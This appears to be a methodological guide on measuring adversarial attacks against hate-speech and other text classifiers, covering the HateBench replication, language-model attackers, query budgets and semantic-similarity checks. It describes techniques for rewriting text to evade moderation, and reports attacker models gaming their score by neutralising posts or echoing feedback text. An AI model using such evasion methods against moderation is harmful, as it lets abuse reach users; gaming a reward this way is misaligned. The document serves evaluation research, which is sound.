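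### What happened when HateBench was repeated

The HateBench paper didn't state its thresholds. Becker and colleagues learned about them by contacting its researchers, and also worked them out from the published data by finding the lowest score among texts marked hateful and the highest among texts marked non-hateful.

Shen and colleagues used two thresholds for OpenAI's older moderation model. A text needed a score of only 0.055 to be selected as hate speech, but the attack used a threshold of 0.37. A text that scored 0.2 would therefore be selected as hateful but already count as non-hateful when the attack began. Six of the 120 texts, or 5%, were below the attack threshold from the start. For Perspective and TweetHate, the selection and attack thresholds were the same.

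Becker and colleagues think that the mismatch probably inflated the success rates. It certainly would if the six texts counted as successes, but the published rates suggest that they didn't. DeepWordBug's original rate against the older moderation model was 0.728. No whole number of flips out of 120 gives that figure, since 87 gives 0.725 and 88 gives 0.733. But 83 flips out of 114 does give 0.728, and 114 is 120 minus six. The rates for TextFooler (0.974) and the paraphrase attack (0.939) also fit 114 texts and not 120. The software apparently skipped the six texts. Had it counted them as successes, DeepWordBug's rate would have been only slightly higher:

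(83 + 6) ÷ 120 = 74.2%

The sample also underrepresented texts from jailbroken models, meaning models that a prompt had tricked into ignoring their safety rules. These texts made up 95% of the HateBench hate speech from which the sample should have come, but only 83% of the sample.

Becker and colleagues therefore drew a fresh random sample of 120 texts from the same dataset, using the attack thresholds for selection, and reran the attacks. The ASR was 0.062 (about six percentage points) lower on average across 12 comparisons. They say these comparisons cover Moderation and TweetHate, but their tables give an average of 0.062 only for Perspective and TweetHate, with six attacks on each.

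To check whether the fall was consistent, the researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the 12 differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and then looks at which ranks belong to rises and which to falls. Ten of the rates fell and two rose. The two rises were also the smallest differences, 0.011 and 0.016, so they have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. If each difference were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns. In only five of them do the ranks of the rises add up to 3 or less:

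5 ÷ 4,096 = 0.0012

The paper reports this p-value. By comparison, when the researchers reran the attacks on the original 120 texts, the same kind of test showed no significant difference from the published rates (p = 0.44).

The small p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats the 12 differences as independent, even though they all come from the same two sets of texts. If the new sample happened to contain more blatant hate speech, nearly every attack would do worse on it. The result is closer to a single comparison of two samples than to 12 separate ones.

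The researchers suggest that a few borderline texts, about 5% of the sample, are enough to explain the fall. They didn't test this, and replacing six of the 120 texts can change a rate by at most five points, while the fall averaged 6.2 points. The fall occurred for the two classifiers whose thresholds had matched all along.

Chance more plausibly explains much of it. Becker and colleagues caution that, with only 120 texts, part of the difference may come from which texts each sample included, and they recommend larger and more varied sets. If an attack's true success rate is 85%, the difference between the rates measured on two random samples of 120 texts has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The shortage of jailbroken texts in the original sample may also have contributed, although nobody has measured its effect.

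The order of the attacks changed much less than the rates. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the attacks' positions in the two lists instead of their rates. The result was 0.92, where 1 means that the order is identical. TextFooler had the highest rate against both classifiers on both samples, and DeepWordBug the lowest. Some attacks in between changed places. For example, the paraphrase attack rose from fifth to third against Perspective. The HateBench figures therefore support the claim that TextFooler flips more verdicts than DeepWordBug more strongly than the claim that TextFooler's success rate against Perspective is 97% rather than 88%.

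### What to fix before the attack

A tester who has already seen the results can choose to report a success rate of 60, 75 or 80 percent for the same experiment, or try several thresholds and keep the most convenient one. Publishing the main choices beforehand prevents this.

The threshold should be the one that the platform uses. Testers who have to choose it themselves can use a separate set of labelled texts, and must then apply the same value when selecting the texts and judging the rewrites. The plan should also name the version of the classifier. Testers need to run the attack separately for each threshold, because they can't recalculate the ASR for another threshold from the saved scores. Many attacks stop as soon as the verdict flips, so an attack run at 0.37 will leave many rewrites with scores just below 0.37. At a threshold of 0.30, these would count as failures, although an attack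 run at 0.30 would have kept going.

The eligibility rule should use the attack threshold and include any limits on text length or the number of texts. The final report should give how many texts each rule removed. When the test compares classifiers, the plan has to specify whether each one is tested on its own eligible texts or only on those that all of them caught.

The plan should describe who or what wrote the texts, who labelled them and how the tester will draw the sample. Comparing the sample with the full dataset before the attack can reveal a faulty draw, such as one with 83% jailbroken texts when the full dataset has 95%.

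Finally, the tester should run a no-attack baseline by sending the original texts through the whole procedure without rewriting them. Every eligible text should keep its verdict. For OpenAI's older model, this check would have found the six texts in HateBench. It is useful even when the thresholds match, because a commercial classifier's scores can change between selection and attack. HateBench's published rates for Perspective fit 119 texts better than 120, as would happen if one text's score had fallen below the threshold after selection. The tester should run the baseline immediately before the attack and exclude any text that fails it from both the numerator and the denominator.

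## Running a language model as the attacker

Once the tester has fixed the texts, threshold and denominator, a language model can run the attack. It needs only a written instruction and some feedback, whereas older attacks need a program for each type of edit. It can also change the text more freely, so it can lower a classifier's score by removing what made the text hateful.

### The 2024 experiment

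Struppek and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2024, with models that are now old and small. They took 643 English tweets, none with hashtags or user tags, from a dataset of hate speech against women and immigrants. The target classifier was a version of BERT trained to detect English hate speech, and it gave the tweets an average score of 0.79. The attackers were three open models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5. GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused the task.

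At each step, the attacker model received a general instruction and its earlier versions of the tweet with their scores, and wrote a new version. The loop ended in success once a score fell below 0.5, or in failure after 50 updates. If an output contained no usable text, the program queried the model again, giving up after 25 steps in a row without usable text.

The researchers ran each model twice, once with no limit on the changes and once rejecting any output with more than 10 edits in a single step. The averages below cover only successful attacks.

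| Attacker model | Edits allowed per step | Success rate | Updates | Edit distance | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No limit | 74.96% | 5.73 | 26.76 | 85.06% |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 69.83% | 4.28 | 14.11 | 89.84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | No limit | 90.51% | 4.30 | 27.68 | 77.68% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 | 76.82% | 5.03 | 16.21 | 86.39% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | No limit | 96.73% | 6.57 | 55.32 | 49.60% |
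| OpenChat 3.5 | 10 | 45.41% | 6.28 | 14.30 | 86.27% |

The limit lowered the attack success rate by about 5 points for Mistral and 14 for Mixtral, but OpenChat fell from 622 successful attacks to 292. That took OpenChat from the strongest attacker to the weakest, so a ranking of attacker models depends heavily on how much they may change the text.

The limit applied to each step, so a rewrite could still end up far from the original after several steps. Even with the limit, the average distance was 14 to 16 edits. The standard deviations were larger than these averages, so most successful rewrites were close to the original and a few were far from it.

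### The distance ratio

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one text into another. Ten edits are a lot in a short post and very few in a long one, so Struppek and colleagues also reported a ratio that takes length into account:

distance ratio = 1 − distance ÷ (length of original + length of rewrite)

A ratio of 100% means the texts are identical. The lowest possible ratio depends on whether a substitution, which replaces one character with another, counts as one edit or two. If it counts as one, two texts of 50 characters can be at most 50 edits apart, so the ratio can't fall below 1 − 50/100, or 50%. If it counts as two, a deletion plus an insertion, the texts can be 100 edits apart and the ratio can fall to zero.

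The paper's description of the distance suggests one edit, but its examples show that the ratio counts two. One model substituted three characters in a 28-character post, and the reported ratio was 89.29%:

1 − (3 × 2) ÷ (28 + 28) = 89.29%

Counting each substitution once would have given 94.64%. The *Levenshtein module* documentation for RapidFuzz, an open-source library for comparing texts, describes a ratio that uses the same formula and counts only insertions and deletions, which is equivalent to giving substitutions a weight of 2. The library's separate distance function counts a substitution once by default, so if the researchers used both functions, the distance and ratio columns may count substitutions differently.

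The lowest possible score is zero, so OpenChat's average of 49.60% means that about half of the characters in the two texts matched in order. If the lowest score for texts of equal length were 50%, the same average would mean that OpenChat had replaced nearly everything. In practice, unrelated texts score well above zero because they share some letters in order by chance.

A high ratio doesn't show that a rewrite kept its label. In the earlier example, "People from [group] are selfish", adding "not" before "selfish" inserts four characters and gives a ratio of 93.9%, higher than any average in the table, but removes the insult. "People from [group] always put themselves first" keeps the insult and has a ratio of only 71.8%. A filter set at 80% would keep the harmless rewrite and discard the insulting one. Embedding similarity, which compares meaning instead of letters, is a common alternative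 but has its own faults.

### Succeeding by removing the hate

Some of the successes in the 2024 experiment were not classifier errors. For example, OpenChat rewrote a post insulting a man as "Bro is a nice dude, please don't be rude". The post's score fell from 0.82 to 0.07, so the rewrite counted as a success.

The edit limit didn't prevent this. Another post, about saving up for shoes, contained a swear word and an insult. With the limit on, OpenChat returned "I'm saving money rn to buy those Puma shoes." The score fell from 0.68 to 0.03, and the distance ratio was good, at 82%. Deleting the two words and their spaces takes 13 edits, which fit easily into two steps. In a third case, Mixtral's output was just "Prediction Score: 0.5823;", a fragment of the feedback it had received. The classifier gave this a score of 0.02, low enough to count as a success.

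Struppek and colleagues don't report how many rewrites stopped being offensive in this way. They also give no human validation rate, so nobody can convert the 96.73% into a valid success rate.

These failures occurred because the program checked only the score and, in some runs, the number of edits. It did not check whether the model had followed the instruction to preserve the meaning. If a rewrite was still hateful and the classifier caught it, the model had to try again. If a rewrite had become harmless, the classifier usually gave it a low score and the loop ended. An attacker rewarded only for lowering the score can therefore succeed by making the text harmless.

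Harmless rewrites distort the ASR more when the classifier is better. Suppose an attacker model rewrites 100 hateful posts and makes 20 of them harmless. A weak classifier passes those 20 and misses 40 of the 80 that are still hateful, so its ASR is 60% and a third of the flips are invalid. A stronger classifier also passes the 20 but misses only 5 of the 80, so its ASR is 25% and four-fifths of the flips are invalid.

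Stopping at the first flip can also hide weaknesses in the classifier. If a harmless rewrite ends the loop at the third update, the tester never learns whether the tenth would have evaded the classifier while staying hateful. Removing the invalid flips afterwards therefore gives a valid success rate, but it may be lower than the attacker could have reached. To avoid this, the program can check inside the loop whether each rewrite is still hateful and continue if it isn't.

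Safety training also pushes some models towards harmless rewrites. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tried paraphrasing incoming texts as a defence against attacks. They found that language models often neutralised hateful intent even when asked only to paraphrase. Similarly, if the program mistakes a refusal such as "I can't help with that" for a rewrite, the classifier will probably label it "not hateful", and the refusal will count as a successful attack.

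### Training an attacker to lower the score

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a small paraphrasing model to fool classifiers of film reviews and financial news. The financial classifier labelled sentences positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. During training, the model received a reward for each paraphrase:

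reward = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V))

V is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the original label. δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every constraint and 0 otherwise, so an unacceptable paraphrase gets no reward. The reward reaches its maximum of 10 once confidence falls by 0.29. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original way of paraphrasing.

One constraint, meant to protect the label, rejected a paraphrase if another model gave a probability of 20% or more that it contradicted the original. Others required a minimum embedding similarity and acceptable grammar. The researchers added two more after the model found ways to earn rewards with very short sentences and with phrases such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end. During training, the model also contradicted a negative film review by dropping "fails to", which turned the criticism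 into praise.

In testing, the model produced 48 paraphrases of each sentence, and the attack succeeded if at least one changed the classifier's verdict and passed the constraints. On the 159 financial test sentences, the success rate rose from 11.3% (18 sentences) before training to 88.1% (140 sentences) after it.

Three annotators then judged whether samples of the successful paraphrases had kept the original label. They found that 59% of the trained model's paraphrases had, compared with 100% of the untrained model's and 50% of those from an attack that edits individual words. Training had made the attack about eight times as successful by the automatic count, but that count included many invalid paraphrases whose label had changed, even though the reward included a check on the label.

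The human check started from only 41 sentences, and the untrained model had successful paraphrases for just 18 of them. The other two methods also had to handle the remaining 23, which may have been harder to paraphrase without changing the label. The annotators were co-authors, but they didn't know which method had produced each example.

The checked paraphrases also came from a different method of generating text. With that method, training raised the success rate about sixfold, from 13.2% to just under 80%. If 59% of those successes were valid, the valid success rate would be about 47%, more than three times the untrained model's success rate. This estimate is crude because a sentence can have several successful paraphrases, and only some of them may keep the label. Training probably produced a stronger attacker, but the success rate exaggerated the improvement.

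### Query budgets and repeated tries

The query budget is the number of rewrites or classifier calls allowed for each text. A larger budget raises the success rate even if the attacker gets no better. If each try has probability p of causing a flip, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one flip in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% in ten tries, 39% in fifty and 63% in a hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how more tries raise the success rate in tests that try to get chatbots to comply with harmful requests. One study they criticise allowed 392 tries per request, enough to turn a 1% chance into 98%. In their own experiment, Llama 2, an older chatbot, complied at least once in 50 tries with 83% of 160 requests. The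 only attack was repeating each request at a setting that made the chatbot's answers more random.

A classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time, so an attacker gains from more tries only by submitting new rewrites. A fair baseline is an ordinary paraphraser given the same number of tries, such as Roth and colleagues' untrained model. With 48 tries per text, it had a success rate of 42.2% on a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. So much of an attack's success rate can come from rewording a text many times and keeping a version that fools the classifier.

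The formula usually exaggerates the effect of extra tries, because some texts are harder to flip than others. Suppose half of the texts have a 2% chance of a flip on each try and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but a hundred tries would flip only 43% of the texts instead of 63%. In Roth and colleagues' question test, the untrained model averaged 1.9 successful paraphrases out of 48 per question, or about 4%. If every paraphrase had the same independent chance of success, 86% of the questions would have had at least one success, about twice the actual figure.

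The results of repeated attempts on the same text are also correlated. Paraphrases of one sentence are often nearly identical, so if one fails, the next will probably fail too. In a feedback loop, the model builds on its earlier attempts. The scores may help it find a better approach, or it may keep making small changes to one that doesn't work. In the 2024 experiment, Mistral's successful attacks took fewer than six updates on average, but its attacks failed on a quarter of the tweets despite a budget of 50 updates. Some of the failed attacks may have stopped early because Mistral returned nothing usable, but those tweets were probably harder for it to change in a way that lowered the score.

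Testers should specify what counts as a try. Struppek and colleagues counted updates but not rejected outputs. Up to 24 rejections could precede each update, so 50 updates might require 1,250 outputs. Roth and colleagues' budget of 48 excludes the classifier calls made during training, which ran for up to 200 passes over 1,370 financial sentences. That could add 274,000 calls for the training paraphrases alone.

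An attacker can also practise on a stand-in classifier. In another HateBench attack that Becker and colleagues repeated, the program altered each text until the stand-in no longer classified it as hateful. Calls to the stand-in use the attacker's computing time, but the platform that runs the real classifier can't see or limit them.

A tester should record the number of outputs from the attacker model and the number of calls to each classifier. Saving every rewrite with its score, rather than only the final result, also lets the tester calculate the success rate after one, five or fifty tries.

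### How studies from 2025 and 2026 count a success

Recent studies that use language models as attackers measure different things. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares people and language models as attackers on a classifier that separates truthful statements from lies. It reports the fall in AUC and the number of attempts needed for the largest change in the classifier's confidence, but not a success rate. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

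The classifier's AUC fell to 0.59 after people rewrote the statements, but only to 0.77 after language models did. After the language models' rewrites, the classifier recognised only 9% of the lies but 96% of the truthful statements, because the models had made nearly everything look truthful. This defeats a fixed threshold but preserves much of the ranking, so a success rate measured only on lies would have made the models look like very strong attackers. An attacker model that makes every post sound milder could have the same effect on a hate speech classifier.

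Sultana and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target classifier, either GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, labeled the original text correctly but changed its verdict within eight rounds of feedback. A language model also had to rate the similarity of the original and the rewrite at least 6 or 7 out of 10, depending on the model. On hateful and offensive tweets, the main attack succeeded 96.81% of the time against GPT-4o and 98.88% against Llama.

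The researchers read the rewrites and noticed "certain neutralizing effects". In the hate speech and toxic comment tests, the rewrites seemed less aggressive than the originals. The researchers don't report how many rewrites no longer fit their original label. In one example, the attacker model received an automatically written instruction to remove the hateful language and make the tweet respectful. If the model did so, the classifier's new label was correct.

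Requiring a minimum similarity score didn't prevent this problem. GPT-4o's rewrites of hateful tweets averaged 8.6 out of 10 for similarity, higher than its rewrites in the other three tasks with reported averages. Raising the minimum from 5 to 7 left its success rate on these tweets almost unchanged, at 94.62% and 96.8%. A polite version of an abusive tweet can still describe the same person and event, which may be enough for a high score.

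Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful rewrites on another classifier, and all of the hate speech rewrites got past it. They take this as evidence that the attack transfers well between models. But if the rewrites were no longer hateful, any good classifier should have passed them.

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) make keeping the harmful label part of the attacker's goal. Their benchmark tests language models as moderators of Chinese posts, including abuse, pornography, spam and fraud. Over 12 rounds, the attacker works on groups of similar posts and keeps a new approach only if it improves the group's score. Each post contributes its evasion result (0 or 1) multiplied by a rating of how recognisable its harmful intent still is, so a rewrite that loses that intent adds little or nothing.

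A rewrite counts as a success if it gets past the moderator and its rating is at least 0.5. Across seven leading models, the average success rate was 80.3% overall and 62.5% for abusive posts. The formula doesn't require the moderator to have caught the original, and every original had already got past a real platform's moderation, so the rate may include posts that the moderator would have missed anyway.

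Human annotators checked 438 rewrites that had evaded the moderators and judged 81.3% of them still harmful. Among those that also passed the automatic check, 83.8% were harmful, so the check barely raised the harmful share. It also accepted only 64.0% of the harmful rewrites. By these percentages, about 356 of the 438 were harmful, and the check accepted about 272, of which about 44 were harmless. Jian and colleagues describe their success rate as a conservative estimate because the check rejected more harmful rewrites than it accepted harmless ones. That is reasonable for the total in this sample, but about one in six of the counted successes was invalid, and the check accepted more than half of the harmless rewrites.

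Repeated attempts make such mistakes more likely to affect the result. If an automatic check wrongly accepts 5% of harmless rewrites, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker that submits 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. A check that looks accurate on a random sample of rewrites may therefore do much worse on the ones that end the loop. Human reviewers should read those final rewrites, because the success rate is based on them.

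## Checking that the meaning survived

Reading every final rewrite is slow and unpleasant, so most studies use software to check whether a rewrite kept the original's meaning, and have people read only a sample. The software mostly measures shared wording or similarity of topic, and a rewrite can score high on both even if its meaning has reversed. For example, a sentence that denied the original insult had an edit distance ratio of 93.9%.

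### How the automatic measures work

The simplest measure is the modification rate, the share of words changed. Adding "not" to the five-word sentence "People from [group] are selfish" is a change of 20%. Rewriting the original as "People from [group] always put themselves first" replaces two words and adds two, a change of 80%. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), on attacks against language models that review research papers, instead divides the number of changed characters by the average length of the two texts. By that count, adding "not" is a change of only 12%. Like the edit distance ratio, both versions measure only the amount of editing.

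METEOR comes from research on machine translation. It pairs each word of the rewrite with the same word in the original, or with one that has the same stem or is a listed synonym. P is the share of the rewrite's words that find a partner, and R is the share of the original's words that do. The 2005 version combines them like this:

METEOR = [10PR ÷ (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matches)³]

Chunks are unbroken runs of matched words, so the second bracket lowers the score when the words come in a different order. The sentence with "not" matches all five original words in two chunks and scores 0.95. The paraphrase matches only "People from [group]" and scores 0.57. A synonym list can connect "selfish" with "egotistic" but not with "put themselves first".

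Sentence encoders were meant to solve this problem. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with related content similar lists. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, produces 512 numbers for each text. If e and e′ are the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, their cosine similarity is:

cos(e, e′) = (e · e′) ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖e′‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their vector lengths. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

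To judge whether a rewrite has kept its meaning, the tester must choose a cut-off for the cosine similarity, which is the ε in TextFooler's definition of an adversarial example. The attack program discards any rewrite below the cut-off and keeps searching. A lower cut-off therefore raises the ASR and lets rewrites stray further from the original meaning. The same score can also mean different things for different encoders, because some give fairly high scores even to unrelated sentences. Before comparing 60 encoders in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) adjusted each one's scores by its average similarity for 250,000 random pairs of sentences.

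BERTScore compares words instead of whole sentences. BERT gives every word an embedding that depends on the words around it, and the program finds the closest partner for each word in the other text:

R = average, over the words of the original, of the best cosine with any word of the rewrite

P is the same average taken over the words of the rewrite, and the final score is 2PR ÷ (P + R). If the five shared words in the earlier example each have a best match of 0.95, and the best match for "not" is 0.60, then R is 0.95, P is 0.89 and the score is 0.92. One badly matched word among six barely lowers the score, and it would lower it even less in a longer post.

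Perplexity is a stand-in for fluency. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of the log probabilities)

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and lower values mean more predictable text. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The calculation doesn't use the original text, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning still gets a low perplexity. Real posts full of slang and typos get a high one, and a language model's tidy rewrite may look more natural than the human post it replaced. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024), a study of attacks on search rankings, found that perplexities for originals and language-model rewrites overlapped so much that a filter would have missed many rewrites or rejected many originals. Some researchers use a classifier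 of grammatical acceptability instead, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), but a sentence with the opposite meaning can be grammatical too.

### Why opposites look alike

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) replaced the last word of "This movie is so good" and used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare each new sentence with the original. The cosine similarity was 0.90 with "bad" and 0.89 with "tasty", which they treat as close in meaning to "good". Any cut-off that accepts "tasty" therefore also accepts "bad".

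Herel and colleagues trace this to how such models learn. BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words around them, and part of the Universal Sentence Encoder's training has it predict a sentence from its neighbours. Words that appear in the same surroundings therefore end up with similar embeddings. People write both "this movie is so good" and "this movie is so bad" in reviews, while "tasty" mostly appears near words about food. "Welcome" and "ban" can also share the same surroundings, as in "We should welcome people from [group]" and "We should ban people from [group]".

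Different training can make sentence encoders less insensitive to negation. Chiang and colleagues built six sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, in which the second sentence repeated the first with a synonym, an antonym, a typo, a random word or one of two kinds of negation. Encoders trained without labelled examples were all fairly insensitive to negation. Most of those trained on paraphrases, including examples of contradiction, were very sensitive to it. But encoders trained on every available dataset, 1.17 billion pairs in all, mostly rated a negated sentence as closer to the original than one with a synonym. Datasets that teach contradiction made up only 0.24% of those pairs.

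A good score on a standard similarity benchmark doesn't show that an encoder can tell whether a word-level rewrite kept the original's meaning. Two encoders with nearly equal benchmark scores behaved very differently on pairs of originals and rewrites, which usually share far more words than benchmark pairs do. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that the usual definition of similarity in this research is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

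Newer encoders still give high similarity scores to sentences with different meanings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words and finds a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system that used a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.60 to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of the 56 such rewrites. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.9608. All 56 scored at least 0.832, so the cut-off was far too low. No other value would have worked well either, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, overlapping heavily with the altered ones.

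Frias's explanation is that people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing nearly every word. In his texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. When he compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best encoders distinguished them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing, so embeddings contain some information about whether the meaning changed. The study is small, with ten pairs in each condition and a single annotator, and its texts are software and clinical instructions, not posts.

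### Resetting the cut-offs

A tester can choose the cut-off by asking people when a rewrite stops preserving the original meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* did this in 2020 for two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and the Genetic attack. For each attack and dataset, ten paid workers rated each of 100 successful rewrites of film or business reviews. They saw the original and the rewrite side by side in random order, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set the cut-off at an average of 4. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

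The grammar-checking software LanguageTool found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of Genetic's. Workers also read film reviews one at a time and judged whether each was original or altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The researchers then raised TextFooler's similarity cut-offs. In a separate survey, they asked workers whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between word embeddings from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. For whole sentences, they tried five cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate 100 rewrites at each, and chose 0.98, using an encoder based on BERT. They also rejected any rewrite that added a grammar error.

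| Dataset | Meaning score: before → after | ASR: before → after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 76.0 |

On two further datasets, which had no human ratings, the ASR fell by 80.3 and 87.3 percentage points. Herel and colleagues repeat the result as a decline of "over 70%", which understates it, because the five rates fell by 84% to 94% in relative terms.

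Most of the fall came from the word-level cut-off. Without it, the success rate on Yelp rose back to 74.6%. Removing only the sentence-level cut-off gave 22.9%, and removing only the grammar check gave 5.8%. The word embeddings came from a method designed to push antonyms apart, which may be why a strict limit on them helped so much.

The cut-offs also changed which attack looked better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than Genetic's because its check on meaning was more lenient. When the researchers ran both search methods with the same cut-offs, Genetic succeeded more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% with the loose cut-offs and 12.0% versus 10.6% with the strict ones.

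A strict cut-off also rejects good rewrites. In one review, the original TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept. The strict version found no rewrite of that review. The paper concludes that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That follows only if the strict limits don't exclude too many rewrites that people would accept.

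### Counting only the rewrites that people accept

Herel and colleagues kept the attack's constraints loose, then used human ratings to correct its success rate. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets, including one of hate speech tweets, and tried three checks on meaning: the Universal Sentence Encoder, BERTScore and an encoder of their own. Five annotators, all native or highly proficient English speakers, then rated a sample from each setting, usually 100 pairs.

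The annotators rated their agreement that the two texts had "similar meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), ignoring typos and grammar. Pairs averaging 2.5 or more counted as similar. The researchers multiplied the share of similar pairs by the ASR to get what they called the "real" attack success rate. On hate speech tweets, this rate reversed the ranking of the three checks. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

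| Check on meaning | ASR | Pairs judged similar | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| BERTScore | 65.8% | 57% | 37.5% |
| The researchers' own encoder | 65.6% | 70% | 45.9% |

BERTScore's lead over the new encoder on ASR is two texts in 1,000, which is too small to matter. The adjusted rates differ by much more, but each is based on only 100 pairs. The Universal Sentence Encoder's 39% is about 2.6 standard errors below BERTScore's 57%, so its last place is fairly secure. The new encoder's 70% is about 1.9 standard errors above BERTScore's rate, so chance could explain its lead.

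The new encoder also had the highest adjusted rate on the other three datasets. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the rate fell from 75.4% to 20.4% on offensive tweets and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp reviews. The paper's summary says up to 70% of rewrites from existing attacks should be discarded, but the Yelp figures imply 92%.

Herel and colleagues were testing their own encoder, and some of their choices favoured it. The encoder averages the embeddings of seven classifiers. They chose these from more than 40 by trying combinations on 400 pairs that people had already rated. One of the seven was trained on Yelp reviews and another on film reviews. The largest gain, about five times the adjusted rate of either rival, came on Yelp. None of the seven was trained on hate speech, so the tweets are a fairer test. In the "good" and "bad" example, the new encoder gives 0.63 for "bad" and 0.95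 for "tasty", which only just meets the researchers' recommended cut-off of 0.95.

They also ran the strict version of TextFooler from 2020. On hate speech tweets with the Universal Sentence Encoder, its ASR was 2.6% and its adjusted rate was 2.4%, based on 23 rated pairs. Nearly all of its few successful rewrites were acceptable. After correction by human ratings, the loose attack found about eleven times as many acceptable rewrites against the same classifier, so a platform that relied on the strict attack would think it was much safer than it was.

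The easier human standard may explain part of that gap. The 2020 study warns against asking about similarity, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Averaging the ratings can also hide what most annotators thought. If five annotators give 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2.6 and the pair counts as similar, although three of the five disagreed.

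### What readers notice

Herel and colleagues showed every rewrite next to its original, but readers of a real post see only the rewrite. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 texts. All the texts were film or business reviews of at most 50 words, and the rewrites came from nine attacks that replace words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each person read five rewrites mixed with the originals of five other reviews, one at a time.

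Readers gave the rewrites the expected label, positive or negative, 71.86% of the time. They agreed with the dataset's label for only 88.78% of the unaltered originals, so they disagreed with about 11% of the labels even without an attack. The attacks therefore account for only roughly 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the rewrites.

Readers suspected computer alterations in 60.33% of the rewrites and 21.43% of the originals. When they suspected a rewrite, they identified 45.28% of the changed words, or 52.38% if they were told how many words had changed. They were more suspicious when the meaning was unclear or more words had changed.

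Later in the questionnaire, readers saw rewrites beside their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived. The average was 2.11 out of 4, where 2 stood for "somehow". BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, both scored 1.7. Readers gave their rewrites the expected label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. One would expect this, since words that fit the same context include opposites. Another attack, Kuleshov, kept the expected label 86.8% of the time but scored just 2.09 for meaning, so readers often saw a change in meaning but not in the verdict on the film or restaurant.

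Grammar was harder to measure. Readers said that 40.6% of the rewrites had errors missing from the originals, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that a grammar checker can't replace people. Oddly, they also report that readers were less suspicious of rewrites in which they saw grammar errors. A coding mistake may explain this. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, but the results make more sense if someone counted "yes" as "errors present". As reported, CLARE had the most rewrites with errors (53.8%) but the fewest with added errors (16.4%), while BERT-Attack had the fewest with errors (23.7%) but the most with added errors (55.4%). Reversing the answers about grammar rules would put CLARE lowest and BERT-Attack highest on both measures.

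### Entailment models and language models as checkers

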